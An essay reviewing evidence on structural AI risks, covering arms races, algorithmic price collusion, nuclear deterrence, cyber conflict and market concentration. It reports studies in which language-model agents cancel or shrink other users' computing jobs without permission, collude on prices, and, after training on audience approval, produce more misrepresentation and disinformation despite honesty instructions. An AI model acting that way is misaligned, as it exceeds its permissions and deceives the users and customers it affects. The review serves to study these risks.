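States in a secretive race are quite likely to misjudge their rivals. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and take more risk than it would if it knew the truth. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States developed partly out of fear that Germany was building one. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned that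 a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945, which they carried out even though Germany had already surrendered.

Dafoe roughly estimates how much risk perfectly rational leaders might accept, using the *war of attrition*, a game in which two rivals keep raising the risk until one gives up. If winning would be as great an improvement on the present as the present is on nuclear war, each leader might accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Real leaders could accept even more risk, because they may be overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or believe that their own side is being safer than the other.

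The game also does little to explain why rivals don't make a deal. At p = 0.9, a binding agreement to be careful would be worth 38 to each developer. One obstacle is cheating, and another is shifting power. Imagine two states that must divide something worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 15 by fighting, so each can expect 35. By next year, AI will give one of them a 90% chance of victory. That state could then expect 75 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave its rival with at most 25, less than the 35 it could expect from fighting now.

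The weakening state therefore does better by fighting now. Both would prefer to split the 100 evenly, but the rising state can't credibly promise to respect that split once it is strong enough to demand more. The war is Pareto-inferior, so the formal definition covers it, but a game played once with fixed payoffs cannot show why it happens. Better monitoring of weapons would not solve the problem, because the deal can fail even if neither state cheats or misunderstands the other.

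A deal may still be possible if the stronger side gives up part of its advantage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow, so a pact that suits both sides today may fail as one pulls ahead.

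## Has the mechanism been observed in markets and experiments?

The two-developer game shows how a technology could push sensible rivals towards harmful choices, but it can't show that this happens. Arms races provide poor evidence because governments hide their intentions and nobody can rerun a crisis with different incentives. Pricing software and laboratory experiments are easier to study because researchers can read the instructions a system received and check whether it worked properly. In the best studies, they also remove the incentive and see whether the harm disappears.

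### Programs that learn not to compete

Competition law forbids firms from agreeing to charge high prices, but firms may still end up charging them without any contact if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could learn tacit collusion by itself. It used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation. The program starts by trying prices at random and increasingly chooses those that have been profitable. Two of these programs, each pricing for its own simulated firm, repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each could see what both had charged in the previous period. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate.

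The researchers measured the result on a scale from ordinary competition (0%) to a perfect monopoly (100%):

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If each firm would earn 20 under competition and 30 as half of a monopoly, a profit gain of 85% means that each earns 28.5. Across a wide range of settings for how the programs learned, the average gain was between 70% and 90%.

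The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When one lowered its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. To test whether this threat kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues made the programs give less weight to future profits, so that later punishment mattered less. The profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding prices to the 15 permitted steps could alone have produced a gain of up to 12%. Programs without a memory, which cannot punish price cuts, also priced almost competitively. High prices therefore depended on the incentive to avoid punishment and did not simply result from a failure to find the best price.

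The main weakness of this evidence is that the programs were slow. At a middle setting, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be almost a century for a firm that changed its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, however.

Unlike developers in a race, these firms cooperate, and their cooperation harms their customers. Because the firms gain, the outcome is structural only under a definition that counts total harm, including the loss to customers who stop buying.

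### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the software's effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

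Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market was changing anyway. So the researchers relied on adoption across each station's brand, reasoning that headquarters often helps stations pay for new technology.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter account of the same research, reports that adopting algorithmic pricing raised stations' margins by roughly 15%. A margin is what a station keeps after paying for its fuel, so the price at the pump rose by much less than 15%. In places with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them adopted it, compared with places where none did.

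Harrington (2024) quotes the finding that margins increased "only for non-monopoly stations", meaning those with a local competitor. If the software were only better at predicting what drivers would pay, it should have raised margins at stations without a competitor too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

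This suggests that the software reduced stations' incentive to cut prices. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rivals respond, and software that responds at once removes most of that gain. The software could track every rival's prices because Germany requires stations to disclose them.

The researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not see the software's code, so they can't tell whether separate programs learned to avoid price wars or one supplier's program coordinated its customers. According to Harrington, many German stations used software from the same company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively.

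Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes some evidence that the software makes rents more responsive to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. In some economic models, better forecasts also tempt firms to undercut a cartel when they expect high demand.

### Language models that set prices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't need long practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of competing firms for 300 periods. Each model saw recent prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

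The researchers compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal. The other encouraged bolder experiments and pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but substantially higher under the first set, where profits came close to monopoly levels. When asked, the models given the first set still answered correctly that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on.

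Fish and colleagues then restarted the simulations partway through and replaced a model's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This led the model to set substantially higher prices. The prospect of retaliation was therefore part of the reason for high prices, as it was for the simpler programs.

However, some prices under the first set of instructions were higher than a monopolist would choose. Incentives can't explain that, because a lower price would have earned the two firms more in total. Fish and colleagues say it is unclear what in the models' training makes them wary of price wars. The results probably come from a mixture of sound strategy and habits from training. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also charged prices above the competitive level, so the problem has persisted despite large improvements in ability.

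Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues argue in *Institutional AI* (2026) that such collusion comes from agents successfully pursuing the goals they were given, rather than from any agent being misaligned. They cite experiments such as *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language models divided up a market without being told to. Their explanation fits the Q-learning programs well, because the high prices mostly vanished when Calvano and colleagues removed the incentive. It is less certain for language models, because their prices depend so much on a few words of instruction.

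### Are the firms blameless?

Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a firm that independently adopts pricing software does not break competition law, which mainly targets communication between rivals. A station owner in 2017 could also have bought the software in good faith, as a quicker way to do a tedious job.

This excuse gets weaker as firms learn more. Software developers advertise higher profits, and anyone can now read research on where some of those profits come from. An owner who buys the software hoping that local price-cutting will stop knows that drivers will pay more. Even an owner who mainly wants to save time can now foresee that prices will rise as a side effect.

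Firms that share a supplier of pricing software may be more directly at fault, since a program that draws on data from all of them can coordinate their prices. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents, claiming that it had helped landlords coordinate what they charged. In 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

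Algorithmic pricing also fits the single-agent test poorly, because in a village with two petrol stations, one owner who kept cutting prices could probably bring them down at both. It is good evidence that technology can change incentives in a harmful way, but weak evidence that this can happen with no one clearly at fault.

### Models tuned to win an audience

In the pricing studies, the incentive affects which price a program chooses. It can also shape the AI system itself, if a company trains a model on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by another model chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then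 trained the model on the winning versions, and in a second method also trained it to predict the readers' reasons.

The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but only slightly. Qwen's largest gain was on social media, where it won about 57.5% of contests, versus 50% by chance. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou used another model to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before training and after training with the second method.

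| Type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

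Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case advertised a silicone material that the product description did not mention. El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 189% increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, but most absolute changes are small. They also repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, while election disinformation stayed about the same on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

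The experiment varied whether the models were trained on an audience's approval, but not competition, since both versions of each message came from the same model. A monopolist who trained a model to please customers might get the same exaggerations. The harm came from both incentives and flawed models. The reward favoured exaggeration, and training on it produced models that didn't follow an instruction to be honest. The experiment doesn't show whether real companies face enough pressure to train their models this way.

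One company can also prevent part of the problem. OpenAI's service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train a model through it, but they found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

### One agent for each person

Other experiments keep the models the same and change how people organise them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of users either one agent each or a single shared agent, called a coordinator. They tested up to five advanced models in 77 scenarios where the users had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

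In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. With the model Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%. Separate agents scored 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

Greed does not explain much of this, although it looks like the familiar problem of too many people drawing on one resource. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, many agents did nothing, and the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

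Moving from a coordinator to separate agents changes several things at once. Each agent has a different user to please and knows less about what the others need. The remedies help separate these causes. Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own, while every user kept a personal agent, and scores improved at every group size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

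At the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full. Clearer instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. In the group orders, agents often bought before reading a message about what somebody wanted. Making them read their messages first fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, while trying again fixed 45.5%.

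None of these remedies gave the users the same goals, so the losses came mostly from poor coordination and weaknesses in how the agents handled information, although the users' incentives did conflict. The losses are structural if the term covers any harm from the way agents interact, but they are not good evidence that the payoffs left sensible agents no better option.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

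Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team whose members all worked towards the same result and had no conflicting goals. The team consisted of nine copies of the same model, a project manager and eight programmers. They wanted to know why such teams serve business goals better but behave less ethically than individual agents, as Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had found in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*.

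In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. In the test set, that meant 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but 5 points or less for the two weakest.

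More capable models did not consistently make worse teams, though. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem alone when somebody else could deal with it. The programmers tested their own parts and often did not check whether the finished software was safe. Some who noticed missed cases treated them as another agent's problem. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all the models, but it shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These are statistical associations, and they explained the news results much less well.

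Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety requirements document.

The cause was the division of work, rather than rivalry or a model that always behaves badly, since the same model did better alone. A programmer who sticks to an assigned task is usually doing the right thing, which fits the definition of structure as the options and incentives that come with a position. But the person who sets up the team can fix much of the problem by assigning one role differently, so this case does not pass the single-agent test. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right balance between safety and cost, which a hospital with little money might dispute.

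Groups of AI agents can also do badly because they are too alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning tended to avoid the same road. In one mixed group with many agents, the human travellers averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. An agent could have saved time by switching roads, so the agents were not following their incentives and the outcome was not an equilibrium.

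### Are structural harms from agents still theoretical?

*How are AI agents used?*, the study of 177,000 agent tools, concludes from a review of earlier work that structural risks are still mostly theoretical. One of its examples is a bank run caused by financial agents that all withdraw money at once. The study's own data cover which tools developers publish and how often people download them, so they could not reveal a structural harm if one had occurred.

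The data do show that the conditions for such harms are becoming more common. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents make changes, such as editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. Most of this activity was in software development, which accounted for 90% of downloads.

Other researchers give some support to the study's judgement. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, rely on imagined scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare, and describe research as only beginning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* instead says that dangers researchers had predicted from groups of agents have now materialised. But the incidents it describes involve people misusing agents or agents with harmful aims of their own, so they do not show that harm can arise without either.

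The German petrol stations remain the best evidence from outside the laboratory. They used specialised pricing software rather than general-purpose agents, so this evidence doesn't contradict the judgement about agents, but the two technologies are starting to merge. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest online market for second-hand goods, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite research showing that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms, although successful firms may have been more likely to adopt it.

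## Has AI destabilised nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict?

The first danger Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed in 2019 was that AI might push even a peaceful government to act early in a nuclear crisis or a cyber conflict. They wrote that the plausibility of the nuclear example remained to be seen.

### What a secure second strike does

Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides can credibly retaliate.

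Even a small, poor state can protect itself this way. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 2% of China's population and 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion.

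Suppose a country that doesn't want war comes to believe that its rival can find and destroy all its missiles. Firing them first would make almost no sense, because the rival's own missiles are safe and the rival would fire back. But the country could still act early by moving its launchers out of their bases, letting local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or attacking the satellites and sensors that track its forces.

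Suppose attacking the rival's sensors has a 10% chance of setting off a nuclear war and otherwise removes the danger. If the country does nothing, its rival will strike while it can with probability q. If a nuclear war is equally bad either way, the country does better to attack the sensors whenever q is above 10%. While the country's missiles were safe, q was close to zero because the rival expected retaliation. If its satellites go dark, the rival can't tell whether the country wants to restore the balance or start a war. If the rival expects such an attack, it has a reason to strike sooner, which raises q further.

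AI could cause such a crisis only if it made retaliatory forces easier to find or disable, or if leaders at least believed it had. Those leaders would then have to be frightened enough to take a dangerous step they would otherwise have avoided.

### Destroying everything at once

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay from AI Frontiers, takes the danger seriously but stresses that the attacker must succeed at several things at once. For example, the attacker has to find and destroy the defender's submarines and also prevent *launch on warning*, in which the defender fires as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles.

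If a defender has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, it is only 37%. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The attacker's chance could be higher if one breakthrough in detection exposed every launcher at once.

Fearon doubts that any AI could give a leader a confident estimate of the odds. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The defender can also move its launchers at random. If a commander privately tosses a coin to choose a launcher's next hiding place, no amount of intelligence will predict the result. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable for any machine.

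This is a strong argument against a planned attack by a careful leader, but a weaker one when a leader thinks war is coming anyway and wants to reduce the damage. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against forces that stay as they are, but he expects the greater danger to come from reciprocal fear in an intense crisis, which is the situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

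### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. Navies look for them largely by listening for the sound they make, a method called *passive sonar*. The sound is faint and mixed with the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. AI can pick out patterns that a human operator would miss.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only AI for passive sonar can improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Bruce Jones and David Victor similarly argue in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that the laws of physics keep the seas "far from transparent" for now.

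American missile submarines also have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean (Stefanick, 2025), so an enemy would have to spend vast sums hunting them, with very uncertain results. Warmer water may help the submarines too, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that climate change is shortening the range at which sonar can detect them in most areas.

Other forecasts are less reassuring. Asia Times reports the view of David Stupples, an engineer, that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, much as the skies did with radar. It also cites Chinese articles describing an AI system that could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, reply that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data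 on how each target sounds. Both are hard to get in waters an enemy patrols.

AI might do more to make submarines detectable by speeding up research than by listening for them. An OpenAI paper describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade at that pace would produce as much progress as a century at the old rate, while the United States was still bringing its new Columbia-class submarines into service. The scenario is meant to help planners think and doesn't show that a better detection method exists. But submarines serve for decades, so the value of one ordered today depends partly on how fast the science advances.

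China faces a more immediate problem that has little to do with AI. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the American think tank CSIS, China's missile submarines are far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters near China, where their newest missiles could not reach most of the United States.

### Finding mobile missiles

Crews can hide a truck-mounted missile launcher in a tunnel, under a bridge or among other vehicles. American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraqi launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, and scholars long took this as evidence that mobile missiles were fairly safe. Two later campaigns against Iran give a better idea of what has changed.

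In 2025, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the total, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS attributes the success to years of intelligence work, drones that Israel had smuggled into Iran, and precise air strikes.

AI played a larger part in the American campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It could rank targets, suggest weapons and produce a new target list within minutes of processing the damage reports. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

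Early reports suggested that Iran's missile force was close to collapse. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) cited an Israeli claim of more than 300 destroyed launchers, and analysts who thought 100 to 200 might remain. In April, a CNN report carried by KQ2 gave an American intelligence estimate that about half of the launchers were intact, possibly including some buried by strikes. By May, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could still field about 70% of its launchers, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Iran had also regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites.

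The campaign therefore fell far short of what a disarming strike requires, even with AI helping to choose targets and American and Israeli aircraft flying over the country. Detection was one obstacle, and a shortage of bunker-busting bombs was another. American commanders knew where many of the tunnels were but had too few of these bombs, so they sealed the entrances, which the Iranians then dug out. An attacker using nuclear weapons would not have been so short of explosive power.

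Iran's launchers were also easier to find than a nuclear force in hiding because they were firing. Once a crew pressed the button, the missile left within 15 to 20 seconds, and satellites quickly spotted the heat. A launcher waiting to retaliate gives no such signal until its missile has launched.

CSIS has also used a model published in 2020 by the scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would survive a US attack. It estimates that China could expect none of its missile silos to survive an attack today, and only two or three silo-based missiles to survive one by 2035. Mobile missiles would fare better if China had already sent them out on high alert. Even so, an attack in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

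That would still be terrible destruction, since each warhead is about 28 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. CSIS also warns that the attack would be dangerous to attempt, because it would use up warheads the United States needs to deter Russia, and American aircraft might not be able to fly freely over China while looking for launchers. China's weakness comes mainly from its choice to rely on silos, which anyone can find on commercial satellite images. AI didn't create this weakness, but it could worsen it by improving surveillance of mobile launchers.

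### Disabling the chain of command

An attacker could try to stop the defender from giving the order to retaliate. AI might help by finding a way into the computers and radio links that connect a president to the missile crews.

Fearon thinks that governments can guard against this by *air-gapping* the systems, or physically separating them from outside networks. Where they have to use radio, they can combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Even if an attacker broke the links, the missiles would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before anyone restored contact.

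But some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A state that fears losing contact with its missiles could programme their targets in advance, so that the missiles need no further instructions after launch. A state that fears its silos will be destroyed could adopt launch on warning, but then a false alarm might start a war. Fearon even considers whether a desperate government might hide small nuclear devices in its rival's territory.

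Missile defence provides a precedent. American defences and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appear to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that could travel long distances by itself. Russia kept its ability to retaliate, but there is now another kind of nuclear weapon. If AI has a similar effect, nuclear forces could remain secure while the measures that protect them make an accident more likely.

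States have safer ways to make their own weapons harder to destroy, which don't weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. Submarines could patrol large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. CSIS recommends better protection for American bombers, and short-range defences that can shield missile silos but not cities.

### Fear without the capability

Karl Mueller argues, in the same collection as Fearon, that even if an AI-assisted disarming strike is technically infeasible, a government that thinks its rival is about to achieve one might attack to prevent it. Studies of sonar and missile hunting therefore can't settle whether AI destabilises deterrence. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, expects the most danger during a long period when nobody is sure what the other side's AI can do. She suggests that faster and more open development could be safer.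 Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed encourages developers and governments to neglect safety.

Chinese strategists have expressed growing concern that American non-nuclear weapons could destroy China's nuclear forces, and China is on course to build 350 new missile silos by the 2030s. CSIS thinks Chinese writing consistently shows a desire for nuclear forces that could survive an attack, though other experts attribute the silos to a desire for great-power status or nuclear superiority. AI is at most one of several worries, alongside missile defence and accurate conventional missiles.

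### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

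These statements address the danger that a government will let a machine decide when to fire. They don't make submarines or launchers harder to find. In the 2019 scenario, a human president already makes the decision and is frightened for good reason. Both countries could keep the promise and still face the same pressure to act early.

Better communication could help a little more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of a state visit in September, including regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A president who sees a satellite fail could then ask whether it was an attack. But the answer would help only if the president believed it, and nothing on the list limits efforts to locate nuclear forces.

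The prediction that AI will destabilise nuclear deterrence is untested. Its technical premise, that AI could find hidden nuclear forces, looks doubtful for well-hidden ones, especially American submarines, and stronger for a force as exposed as China's. Nobody has shown that a state escalated in a nuclear crisis because it feared what AI could find. Misuse and malfunction don't explain much of what has happened either. The United States used AI in Iran deliberately and largely as its makers intended. The bombing of a school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, seems to have resulted mainly from out-of-date maps, and it is unclear whether AI contributed to that strike.

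### Why break into a rival's network first?

The other prediction from 2019 was that AI would strengthen cyberattackers more than defenders, and so worsen what scholars call the *cybersecurity dilemma*. A government that wants to protect its power grid can break into a rival's network to learn which weaknesses the rival has found and what tools it is preparing. It has reason to do this early, because finding a way in can take a long time and a crisis may leave only a few days.

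The rival then discovers an intruder in its own system. The access that lets a spy read messages may also let a saboteur delete them or shut down a power station, so the rival can't easily tell what the intruder wants. It has strong reason to assume the worst and break into the other country's networks in return, even though both governments may have set out only to defend themselves.

AI would add to the pressure if it shortened the time an attacker needs. For example, if a government that once expected a year's warning before anyone could black out its capital now expected only a week, waiting for proof of hostile intent would be much riskier. The government might plant its own access in the rival's grid as a threat to hold in reserve, and might be quicker to use it in a crisis.

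### Does AI favour the attacker?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search software for weaknesses. Brundage forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer, and would make cyber warfare much easier to enter. Fearon replies, in effect, that AI should also help defenders find and fix those weaknesses. He thinks the net effect is unclear if both sides have it.

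Once defenders have a repair, though, they must still install it on every machine. Suppose a defender would find a flaw on day 60 and need another 30 days to install the repair everywhere. An attacker who would find the flaw on day 100 would be ten days too late. If AI makes both of them ten times faster at finding flaws, the defender finds it on day 6 and the attacker on day 10. But if installing the repair still takes 30 days, some machines remain vulnerable until day 36, and the attacker has 26 days to attack them.

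The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an equal improvement can help one side more. One remedy would be for the defender to install repairs ten times faster as well, which would let it finish on day 9 and shut the attacker out again. This would be much harder for a hospital that can't switch off its old equipment for an update than for a software company, so the balance could differ between networks.

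The effect also depends on who gets the technology first. Fearon suggests that a state could gain a large military advantage, at least for a time, if it alone could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications. If both sides can break in, Fearon calls the resulting uncertainty a possible "mild force for peace". A general who doesn't know whether an enemy has tampered with the army's computers has less confidence in any complicated plan, so starting a war becomes a bigger gamble.

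That reassurance applies less well to nuclear weapons. A government that suspects an intruder in its nuclear command network might fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate. Even a spy who only wanted to read messages could then cause the kind of alarm that makes a nuclear crisis dangerous.

### Crime, spying and defensive fear

A rise in AI-assisted attacks would not by itself confirm the prediction, which is about governments that attack out of fear when they would have preferred to leave their rivals alone. If a gang uses AI to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom, that is deliberate misuse, and the gang is at fault. The same is true of a state that uses AI to steal the design of a fighter aircraft.

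The prediction is that governments will break into computer networks earlier, or escalate faster, because AI has made waiting more dangerous. From the outside, these intrusions may look exactly like ordinary spying, so an investigator would need to know why officials approved them. Documents could show, for instance, that a government relaxed its rules after learning what a rival's AI could do, but agencies rarely publish such documents.

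The habit of breaking into rivals' systems also predates today's AI by years. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Zwetsloot and Dafoe already described the pressure to break in first as significant in 2019, so the question is how much AI has added to it.

The cyber prediction is therefore also **untested**. Misuse better explains an attack by a criminal or an aggressive state. Defensive fear is a plausible additional motive, but the number of attacks can't show whether it played a part. Whether AI favours the attacker remains open, and may depend as much on how quickly people install patches as on how well AI finds vulnerabilities.

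## Has AI concentrated markets, displaced workers and eroded privacy?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave three economic examples. AI could create monopolies if it brings *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that a firm's cost per customer falls as the firm grows. It could displace workers if it makes spending on machines more attractive than spending on wages. And it could erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell. The evidence is best for the effect on work, because employers keep payroll records.

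### Do large firms have the advantage?

A digital service usually costs a lot to develop and very little to supply to one more customer. Dafoe notes that inventing and training an AI model often takes orders of magnitude more computing than running a copy of it. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and $10 on serving each customer. Its average cost per customer is $110 with 10 million customers and $20 with 100 million. A newcomer that spends as much on training but attracts only 10 million customers can't match the larger company's price.

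Dafoe also describes an opposing force, which is that firms struggle to keep information to themselves. A rival may catch up much faster once it knows something can be done, customers may copy a service they have paid for, and employees may leave with files. If imitation lets the newcomer train an equally good model for $50 million, its average cost with 10 million customers is $15, and the smaller firm can undercut the larger one.

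Market concentration varies across the AI industry and is highest in chips. Nvidia sells most of the processors that developers use to train large models, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Google and Amazon have designed alternatives, but they also rely on TSMC to make them.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the world market for cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. They already led that market before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the AI boom did not create their position, though it has made it more valuable.

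Competition is strongest among model developers. Several companies compete for the lead, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. A leading developer can therefore charge a high price only to customers who need more than the free models can do. But people who run a free model still need chips, and often rent them from a cloud company, so cheap models may shift some of the profits to the chip and cloud markets, which are more concentrated.

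The 2019 mechanism could also favour large firms that merely use AI. But adoption is too widespread for the technology to be limited to a few large firms. Using a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies, Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that applications to start new businesses in the United States remain well above their pre-pandemic level. Neither figure measures market share, and many new businesses stay very small.

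A high chip price mostly transfers money from the companies that buy chips to the shareholders of the company that sells them. Society as a whole loses when the price stops a project that would have been worth the cost of making the chip. Consumers may still do well when an industry is concentrated. Dafoe observes that a billionaire uses largely the same navigation apps, films and social media as someone on a middle income, and thinks free digital services are plausibly worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to a smartphone user.

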